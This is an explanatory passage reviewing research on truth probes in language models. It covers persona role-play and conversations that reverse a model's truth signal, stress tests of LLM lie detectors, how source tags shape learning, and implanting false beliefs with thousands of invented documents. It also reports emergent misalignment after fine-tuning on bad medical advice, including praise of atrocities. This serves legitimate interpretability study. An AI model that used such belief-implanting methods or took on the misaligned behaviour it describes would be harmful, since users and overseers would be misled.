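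One set of texts came from school science. For a question about when New York has its shortest days, a premise might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the claim would be that the answer is December. The other set described pictures that the model had no access to. There, a premise might be that four children are playing in water, which implies the claim that they are wet. Each premise appeared twice, once described as correct and once as incorrect.

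The table gives the average probability of "true" from logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b. The last two columns cover only claims that follow from the premise.

| Texts and training of the probe | No premise, all claims | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
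| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A model could take an earlier statement at face value or rely on its own assessment of whether the statement is true. The science premises are true, so a model that relied only on its own assessment would ignore a text that called them incorrect. But the probe's probability was 0.59 after such a denial, instead of 0.78, so its reading depended largely on what the text asserted.

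For the pictures, the denial made much less difference. The model had no picture to assess, so its own assessment can't explain this. More likely, the probe responded to related words such as "water" and "wet", and the word "incorrect" had little effect. A signal that doesn't change with what a speaker asserts may therefore not reflect independent judgement.

When the researchers replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated statement, probes trained without premises often shifted about as much as they had for the real premise. Training with premises reduced this shift, but on the science texts it was still around half as large as the shift for the real premise. Some of the probes' apparent sensitivity to speakers may therefore be a response to any change in the preceding text.

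Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B before and after fine-tuning to follow instructions. In the later layers of the fine-tuned model, the signal depended more on earlier assertions. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own assessment. They also pushed Llama2-13b's activations for a premise towards "false". The probability of claims that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of claims that contradicted it rose. So the direction affects how the model assesses later sentences, as well as recording its assessment of each one.

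A model can represent two points of view at once. Schouten and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) that used short stories in which the main character is sometimes mistaken. Linear probes trained with labels accurately recovered both what the character believed and what was true in the story. Probes for truth and for a speaker's opinion may therefore both work in the same model, so it matters which one a training method finds.

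### Conversations that reverse the signal

The most striking evidence for a signal that tracks what a speaker would say comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, on yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They ran each question through the model twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and applied a logistic regression probe to the activation at the answer.

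To summarize the results, they calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted into a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when the other answers do.

The researchers trained a first probe on questions with no preceding conversation. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers, the margin became negative even for basic science. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer expected of the model rather than the factual one. They therefore trained a second probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the factual answer as factual, so that it could not succeed by detecting the expected answer.

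They then tested the second probe after two conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness and comes to claim experiences. In the other, it describes the power of chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of each conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

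| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either one |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The researchers inserted these conversations as though Gemma had written them, but got similar results when they held a new conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the signal moved back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Adding an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier statements about chakras moved the signal part of the way back. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a conscious model with Gemma's name.

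Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations reflect the role the model is playing rather than a change in its underlying knowledge or beliefs. The argument between two copies supports this, because a lasting change of belief would not reverse with every message. The stories had only a weak effect, which suggests that subject matter alone is not enough and that it matters whether the model itself made the claims.

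Their steering results were mixed. Pushing activations in a direction that normally makes "Yes" more likely made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation, but had its usual effect after the one about consciousness. The direction came from the token before the answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the signal that reversed. They note this, and add that they tested few conversations, that they don't know what mechanism causes the change, and that asking the question may itself alter the model's role.

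General facts may also have stayed stable partly because the researchers chose the layer in part by how well the probe classified those facts in these conversations, although other layers gave similar results. Questions about a model's consciousness are an awkward test of truth, since people dispute the answers. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and the probe's classifications of them reversed too. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

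### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. The three researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each of these personas, they collected statements that differ in whether they are true and in whether the persona would have accepted them. Their online summary gives these examples for Darwin:

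| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False | The luminiferous aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift across the Earth. |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood, which cover similar subjects. A signal that followed only truth should be similar for both, while one that followed Darwin's opinion should be much higher for the falsehood about the aether.

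The researchers induced the personas by describing the character in a prompt, giving the model 32 questions and answers about the person's life, or fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character. They also used Open Character Training, which first trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then fine-tunes it on the character's descriptions of itself. The role-play worked, and with a prompt the model identified itself as the character every time.

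Their first measure is the gap between how the two kinds of falsehood moved:

gap = Δ(falsehoods the persona accepts) − Δ(falsehoods the persona rejects)

Here Δ is the change in a probe's average raw score from before the role-play. The gap in Δ between accepted and rejected falsehoods was +0.86 with a prompt and +0.93 after persona fine-tuning. A gap of 0.93 means the odds of "true" rose by a factor of about 2.5 for accepted falsehoods relative to rejected ones.

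The gap can be positive even when accepted falsehoods move away from "true", as long as rejected ones move further. This happened at layer 30, where the researchers give separate figures. With a prompt, scores fell by 0.91 for accepted falsehoods and by 1.88 for rejected ones, a gap of +0.97. Scores also fell for plainly true statements, probably because the longer prompt shifts every score.

To measure absolute movement, the group used a calibrated scale. If s is a statement's raw score, and m_false and m_true are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements in the same model, then

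z = (s − m_false) / (m_true − m_false)

On the z scale, an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. After persona fine-tuning, the model wrote fluently as Darwin, but the score for falsehoods he accepted rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, while truths he accepted scored 0.86.

The two measures also used different probes. The researchers measured the gap with the original model's probe and the lift with a new probe trained on each fine-tuned model. When they measured the gap on the calibrated scale with the new probes, it was close to zero after persona fine-tuning. The figure of +0.93 is therefore weak evidence that the model had taken on Darwin's view of the world.

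Other forms of training changed the signal more. The group fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, which can also make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended test questions. This model's lift in the table is for false claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift towards "true" | Stands by a false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim |
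|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The researchers challenged a claim by asking whether the model was sure and adding that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the aether but stayed in role, explaining that he was no physicist. The misaligned model's last two columns cover 13 kinds of falsehood, including harmless ones. It defended those at high rates too, so the figures partly reflect a general reluctance to back down. The lift was more specific, at only about +0.01 for ordinary false facts.

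The +0.124 figure for character training needs some care because the paper calls it a lift in one passage and a gap at layer 30 in another. At layer 56, the calibrated gap was +0.201, and it was positive for all 15 personas. The model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often after character training. The training also lowered the scores of truths that the persona would have rejected, but only with the retrained probes. Persona fine-tuning had no clear effect of this kind.

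Sturgeon's group warns that the probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief. They trained the probes on plain text and applied them to text in a chat format. In that format, the original probe still separated true from false at layer 56 (AUC 0.92) but did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30. The separate figures for each kind of falsehood come from layer 30, so they are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than as evidence of what the model represented.

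The same weakness affects the control experiments, which also used layer 30. Facts about the persona's own life produced a gap of +0.88, compared with +0.67 for facts about other people's lives and roughly +0.35 for general facts. If these figures are roughly right, most of the gap didn't depend on the particular persona. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the persona's own life produced a positive gap.

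### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The signal reversed after a few exchanges in one study but hardly changed in the other, even after fine-tuning. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | Last token of a statement in the user's turn |
| Probe training | General questions, with and without opposite day | True and false statements as plain text |
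| Claims | Topic of the conversation, often the model itself | Science and history |
| Source of the role | A conversation in which the model has made the claims | A prompt, facts about a life, or fine-tuning |
| Measure | Whether factual answers outscore the others | How far falsehoods move |

Part of the contrast comes from the use of different measures. A margin becomes negative when wrong answers score even slightly higher than right ones, whereas the lift measures the size of a change. But Lampinen's group found a real reversal in the order, and there is no sign of one in the calibrated scores after persona fine-tuning, where accepted falsehoods stayed far below accepted truths.

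The token might matter because a "Yes" in the model's turn is the model's own claim, while a statement in the user's turn is the user's. Sturgeon's group tested this by moving the statements into the model's turn, and their results did not change significantly. They didn't turn the statements into yes-or-no questions, so the form of the claim could still matter.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give better evidence about probe training. They had models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. For each question they collected the character's false answer and the normal assistant's true one. They then placed both answers under the character's prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the prompt. The table gives AUCs for four of the probes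 they tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training of the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Similar statements in the model's turn | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Statements in the model's turn, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

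On the same answers, one probe seems to follow the character and another seems to follow the facts, so a single probe can't establish which of the two a model represents. The plain-text probe in the first row is similar to the one Sturgeon's group used. It may have done poorly because Von Klinski's group applied it at layer 18, well before the layers where Sturgeon's group found that such a probe works in a chat format.

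A model told to be a flat-earther is following an instruction when it denies that the Earth is round, so a probe that seems to track the speaker's opinion may instead track obedience. In a further test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The probe in the second row had an AUC of 0.105, so it nearly always scored the wrong answer in the right format higher. The probe in the last row, which was trained on cases where the true answer violates the instruction, got a perfect score on this test.

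Lampinen's second probe had similar protection, because its training included opposite day. It also read answers in the model's own turn. Yet its signal reversed. The best probe in the later study kept an AUC of at least 0.900 in all three models tested, including the same Gemma 3 27B. So neither the model nor a failure to control for obedience is likely to explain the reversal. The main remaining explanations are the kind of question and the conversation in which the model had already made the claims.

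The effect of a persona on truth probes seems to depend on the subject. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia articles, without any persona, and then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal or conservative. The probes remained accurate on other uncontroversial statements under both personas, although one of the three kinds of probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. On disputed subjects, such as election integrity and climate change, the probes' readings depended on the persona. For claims that liberals usually endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal one and well below 50% with the conservative one.

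A one-sentence prompt was enough to cause this, but the effect had limits. Under the conservative persona, the probes still classified many conservative claims as untrue, and the model itself rarely denied climate change. Kozlowski and colleagues used a language model to decide which side would endorse each claim, so these labels reflect expected opinions rather than truth.

These results suggest that a role changes the signal most where the model's default answer is least secure. Gemma got only 78% of the chakra questions right before the conversation began, whereas von Klinski's group kept only questions that the assistant consistently answered correctly, and most of the mistakes in Sturgeon's study contradict well-established science. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma was 86% accurate on the consciousness questions and the signal reversed on those too. A direct test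 would have Gemma, as Darwin, repeatedly defend the aether in a conversation, then apply both groups' probes to the same questions about it. If the signal reversed even for well-established facts, the conversation would matter more than how secure the default answer was.

### The current speaker or a reliable one

The signal for general facts stayed stable in Lampinen's and Kozlowski's experiments. This would happen whether the model assessed truth independently or the signal followed the current speaker, because the speakers would generally accept those facts. A chatbot that claims to be conscious has no reason to deny that space is silent, and liberals and conservatives agree about who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On subjects where the speaker and the facts disagreed, the signal moved towards the speaker in both studies.

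In the informative cases, where the speaker rejects something the model has firmly stored, the evidence mostly suggests that the signal is not just the current speaker's opinion. Persona fine-tuning barely moved Darwin's mistakes up the calibrated scale, and von Klinski's best probe ranked the assistant's true answers above the character's false ones almost every time. The model also represents what the persona would accept. A separate probe could tell accepted falsehoods from rejected ones with 95% accuracy, along the direction that is nearly at right angles to truth. So for well-known facts, the persona's opinion and the truth signal seem to be distinct, at least when the role comes from a prompt or light fine-tuning.

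None of this rules out that the signal is the opinion of one fixed, reliable-sounding speaker, such as the helpful assistant or a typical encyclopaedia, which the model keeps computing while it plays somebody else. Von Klinski's group defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says. They discarded every question the assistant got wrong, so its opinion and the truth agree on all their test cases, and an AUC of 0.976 is equally good evidence that the signal tracks either one. Lu's finding that probes follow a model's own judgment when it is mistaken fits a signal tied to such a speaker, but it also fits a model that assesses claims for itself and sometimes gets them wrong.

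If the signal does belong to a default speaker, fine-tuning can change that speaker's opinions. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice moved false claims about atrocities more than a quarter of the way towards "true". Sturgeon's group suggests that ordinary role-play selects a character the model already contains, while this training partly changes the model's view of the world. That is still a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that the truth direction rotated much more after fine-tuning on bad medical advice than after persona fine-tuning.

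To separate a reliable speaker's opinion from the model's own assessment, researchers would need claims that reliable-sounding sources get wrong but that the model has enough other evidence to reject. The misprinted town population would be such a claim if the hundred websites that copied it were respectable.

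## Whether training gives more weight to reliable sources

Probes show what a trained model represents, but not whether it learned more from some texts than from others. The training rule seems to treat all text alike, since how strongly it raises a token's probability depends only on the probability the model already gave that token. But equally strong updates can have different effects. After training on a claim, a model may use it to answer other questions, or may only become better at reproducing the sentence. To test whether the source makes a difference, researchers can give a model sources with different track records, train it on new claims from each, and measure how much it uses those claims to answer other questions.

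### Two tags with different track records

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran this experiment with sources that had no prior reputation. Each source was a tag made of six random characters. The texts covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, such as when the person was born and what they did. The researchers replaced most of the names with made-up aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" means that xyz stands for Cleopatra.

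They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages:

1. The model learned definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Under the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the definition, so if xyz was Cleopatra, another text gave xyz's occupation as queen. Under the unreliable tag, they never did. An alias defined as Socrates might turn out to have lived in the UK.
2. The model learned new definitions, with new aliases and new people, under both tags. This stage had no questions, so treating the tags differently could not reduce the loss.

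Finally, the researchers asked questions about the new aliases. The model's answers matched an alias's definition more often when the definition had the reliable tag. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, so the characters in the tags can't explain the difference. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

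The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, with almost identical training losses. The difference was in how much each definition affected its other answers. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss on that definition fastest, and let g_q be the gradient for a related question and its answer. In the simplest form of training, a step of size η on the definition changes the parameters by −ηg_d, so the loss on the question changes by about

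−η g_d·g_q

Learning the definition also makes the matching answer more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, but not if they are at right angles. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, before the model had trained on any of the second-stage definitions, this similarity was higher for those with the reliable tag. They don't know what causes the alignment, but the result shows how a training rule that ignores truth can still lead a model to learn more from one source than another.

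The effect first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, perhaps because a model must already know that Socrates did not live in the UK to detect the conflict. It also appeared in LLaMA2-7B and two other model families. But on the direct question, it appeared only when the name came last in the definition, and it weakened when each training step used more texts. All the datasets were small and artificial, and the group leaves a test on real training data to future work.

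The researchers also included second-stage definitions with a tag that was new to the model. On the direct question, the model did better with this tag than with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. If it had simply learned to trust the reliable tag, the new tag should have come second. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with the new one. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did best with the reliable tag, as expected.

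### What the model keeps of the source

A model that learned more from a reliable source might also retain information about which claims came from it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with linear probes on the activations for questions about an alias. When the tag came first in the definition, as in the main experiment, the probes could not identify which tag the alias had been defined with, or whether it had been defined at all. They could identify both when the alias came before the tag. Both orders produced the learning effect, so a source's record can influence what a model learns even when linear probes cannot recover the source. Checking could therefore have made a difference during training even if a probe for checked claims failed.

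The researchers also tested tags that were sometimes wrong. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on how well each definition fitted the answers. As the tags became more informative, the difference in how the model treated them grew. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its false definitions more than the true ones under the other tag, even though answers in the training data contradicted those false definitions. A source's good record can thus outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim. A model would give an unchecked story in a careful geographical survey the same extra weight as the survey's measured heights.

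### Two sources that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested conflicts between sources. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For example, one outlet might report that a chatbot answers in German, and the other that it replies with a country's calling code. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also contained unsourced descriptions, each agreeing with one of the outlets. They then asked GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) what the other 20 chatbots do.

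| How often the unattributed text agreed with TechNews | How often the model's answer agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. At 75% reliability, a model that only reproduced the frequencies would choose TechNews's description three times out of four, and one that always chose the more likely description would choose it every time. GPT-3's results were much closer to those of the second model.

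This effect is larger than the one with the random tags, but the task was easier because the model only had to recall one of two descriptions. It may have stored both and chosen between them when it answered. Berglund and colleagues also asked the model to act on the more reliable description, but the results were inconclusive. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can infer which source to follow, but weaker evidence that it learns less from the other one.

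*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as a search for an explanation, in which the hypothesis that a source is reliable explains why its reports match what other texts imply. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar reading, in which the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". They find this reading insightful but don't think it would have been enough to predict their results.

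### Source labels in pretraining

An ordinary web page's address is something like a tag. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied whether such a tag helps a model use its limited storage well. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was useful data, in which each person appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared.

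Without the junk, models stored about 1 bit of knowledge per parameter. With it, they stored up to 20 times less about the useful people. Adding the same special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. When the useful people appeared 300 times each, the token removed the loss. Nothing in the data explained the token, so the models must have learned what it meant from the texts that followed it.

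But a program had invented the useful and the junk biographies in the same way, so the junk was no more false than the useful data. They differed only in how often they recurred. When the junk instead repeated facts about just 1,000 people, it did no harm. A widely repeated superstition would also count as useful data here, because the marker identified information that the model would need again. That is a good reason to store information, but it is not evidence that the information is true.

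Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of one trained normally on 240 billion.

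Better learning from reliable sites could explain this gain, but so could simpler benefits of knowing which documents belong together. The researchers compared several labels to learn more about the cause:

| Label before each document | Average score on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Site name | 56.7 |
| Random code, one per site | 56.7 |
| Topic written by another model | 56.6 |
| Ending of the address only, such as "org" | 56.2 |

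A random code works as well as a site's name, so the model doesn't need to know the site's reputation. This fits the experiments with random tags, where reputation came entirely from the training data. But topic labels worked almost as well, and a topic such as "technology leader biography" indicates little about whether a page is reliable. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources, or may organize its knowledge better without distinguishing good sources from bad. The gains are also small, and the team trained only one model per setting.

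Later studies don't settle which explanation is right. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, while labels for a document's educational quality or topic made no difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores help if they are fine-grained. If information about quality were the main benefit, even a coarse score should have helped somewhat, so the level of detail seems to matter more.

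All these comparisons use general test scores, most of which have little to do with false claims. Gao's model improved on TruthfulQA from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on more data raised the score to 37.8%. Researchers could test the effect of source reliability directly by adding invented, conflicting facts to pretraining pages from sites with good and bad records, then checking which versions the model adopts.

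Site names affect what a trained model writes. When Gao and colleagues put www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, before common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. With boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts, accuracy was 53.6%. The model had learned that different sites go with different answers, as it would if it had learned types of speaker. This difference in output could arise even if the model had learned equally from both sites.

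### Facts implanted with invented documents

*Believe It or Not* reports that it is often easy to teach a model a falsehood with documents that nobody checked. This should be difficult if models learn mainly from reliable sources. For each of 24 false facts, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

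The fine-tuned models generally used the false facts in related tasks and defended them in arguments. A model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still recommended 450°F. Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Larger models absorbed the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

The researchers then applied a logistic regression probe trained on general knowledge. They counted an implanted fact as successful when the probe classified the false version as true and the original as false. They also ran a stricter test in Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 false facts and 20 true facts, all implanted the same way, plus 20 ordinary facts. A probe trained on 59 of these 60 subjects had to separate true from false on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, the probe couldn't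 succeed just by detecting that a fact came from invented documents.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Ordinary truth probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | Mostly reversed | Missed all of them |
| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | Mostly reversed | Missed three of five |
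| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Mostly reversed | Detected |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Often not reversed | Detected |

Training on invented documents can move a plausible claim to the "true" side, so that no linear probe of this kind can distinguish it from true claims. Probes can still distinguish less plausible claims, but they may not be detecting disbelief. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the stricter probe relied on this difference.

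A persuasive prompt also reversed the ordinary probe's readings, about as well as fine-tuning did. The prompted models often gave up the false fact when challenged, whereas the fine-tuned ones usually kept it. A reversed reading can therefore accompany either a lasting change in what a model has stored or a temporary response to its prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which shows which words an activation in the middle of a model makes more likely in the output. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared when they applied the lens to Qwen3-8B. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. In a model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one false fact, the signal was absent for that fact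 but still appeared for other false facts. The training had changed how the model represented one claim without removing its general ability to recognize falsehoods.

However, Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on documents about a single false fact made the models worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts. The things tested had nothing to do with the implanted fact.

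### What the truth signal measures

The invented documents contained no observations. A language model had expanded one description into thousands of texts. If those texts can make a probe classify a false claim as true and the correct one as false, the signal does not record whether anybody checked the claim. It seems to measure how strongly everything the model has learned supports it. The signal can still represent truth in Harding's sense, but it can be only as accurate as the texts the model learned from.

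The role of plausibility fits this account. *Believe It or Not* found that the probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well training implanted the false fact, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about planets, tides and satellites, most of which the new documents leave unchanged, while a false claim about a golfer's decision conflicts with only a few news reports. The model therefore gets some protection against unchecked claims from other knowledge that contradicts them, but for many unchecked claims it has little such knowledge.

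Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of the sources by making the people and institutions in the documents famous, fictional or absent, and the models' belief in the documents hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

In the experiments on tags, which seem to conflict with this result, some sources were more accurate than others in the training data. Here all the documents agreed, which might convince even a learner that considered credibility. Suppose each document comes from a source that is right 70% of the time, and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. If the sources were independent, agreement among ten of them would raise the odds in favour of the claim to (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 5,000 to 1. The learner's mistake would be to treat the documents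 as independent when they all derive from one description.

Unequal credibility can't explain the next result, in which the researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. These warnings weakened belief in the blatant errors but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible false claims, even though the models, when asked, easily recognized from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy.

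Models use information about sources when they answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims in a prompt and found that they clearly preferred sources with a better reputation. This preference evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will discount a bad source during training.

Slocum and colleagues found one change that did keep the model from treating the false facts as true. They replaced the documents with conversations and added an instruction to pretend that the facts were true, then tested the trained model without that instruction. They think the training changed how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. On this view, a warning protects a model only if it gives the model another explanation for the text, such as a character who would say it.

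The warnings may also have failed because they had no track record. In the first stage of the tag experiment, other texts contradicted the claims under the unreliable tag, so the model could learn that the tag marked unreliable claims. The warnings appeared only with documents that all agreed with one another. Researchers could test this explanation by first training a model on other documents that carry the same warning and make claims the rest of the data contradicts, and then repeating the experiment.

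### Reliable means agreeing with the training data

In none of these experiments could a model compare a source with the world. A source became reliable by agreeing with other text:

| Experiment | What made a source or marker reliable |
|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Its definitions fitted the questions and answers. |
| Berglund and colleagues | Descriptions without a source repeated what it reported. |
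| Allen-Zhu and Li | The facts it marked appeared again and again. |

If the researchers had made the answers false and kept everything else the same, the tag on false definitions would have become the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source seem reliable in the same way.

Sutradhar and Roger in effect built such a source. They trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag in the prompt that stated the document's fact. Some tags stated true facts, but every document agreed with its tag. They then put false facts that were not in the training data into the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model answered simple questions as if the new fact were true, without mentioning the tag, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Using the Jacobian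 lens, they found no more sign of falsehood for these new facts than for true ones.

When challenged, this model gave up the false facts more easily than models that the researchers had each fine-tuned on documents about a single fact. The training had also made the lens somewhat less responsive to false statements outside the tag. Even so, the model had learned to rely on a source that was usually wrong about the world, because that source always matched the text that followed.

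Agreement still helps distinguish careful sources from careless ones, because careless sources tend to make scattered errors. But it can favour a copyist over someone who checks. Suppose most texts are right on 90 topics out of 100 and share a misconception on the other ten. A copyist who repeats whatever most texts say agrees with them on all 100 topics, while a surveyor who checks and is right on all 100 agrees with them on only 90. A careless writer who is right 70% of the time, and makes errors that nobody else makes, agrees with them on at most 70.

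| Source | Right about the world | Agrees with most texts |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor | 100% | 90% |
| Copyist | 90% | 100% |
| Careless writer | 70% | 63% |

A model that ranked sources by their agreement with other sources would correctly put the careless writer last, but it would put the copyist above the surveyor. The surveyor loses points only on the ten topics where checking corrected a common error.

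Krestnikov found a similar limit when the false claims had no source. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, he kept the set of possible wrong solutions fixed and changed only whether a model could learn which one would appear. The correct solution's share of the probability was 5 points above what frequency alone would give when the model couldn't learn this, and 7 points below when it could. The models' preference depended on whether the errors were predictable, and errors that people copy from one another are usually predictable.

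A surveyor's figure could get more weight if the model also considered what each claim implies. In the tag experiment, the answers supported "xyz is Cleopatra" without repeating it, by giving facts about xyz that are true of Cleopatra. Similarly, the number of voters could support the right figure for the town with the misprinted population. This is closer to a real check than counting repetitions, because people can count voters without knowing the town's population. It works only if texts with such related facts exist and the model connects them to the claim. A new measurement may appear in only one text, and Allen-Zhu and Li treated facts that rare as junk in their experiment.
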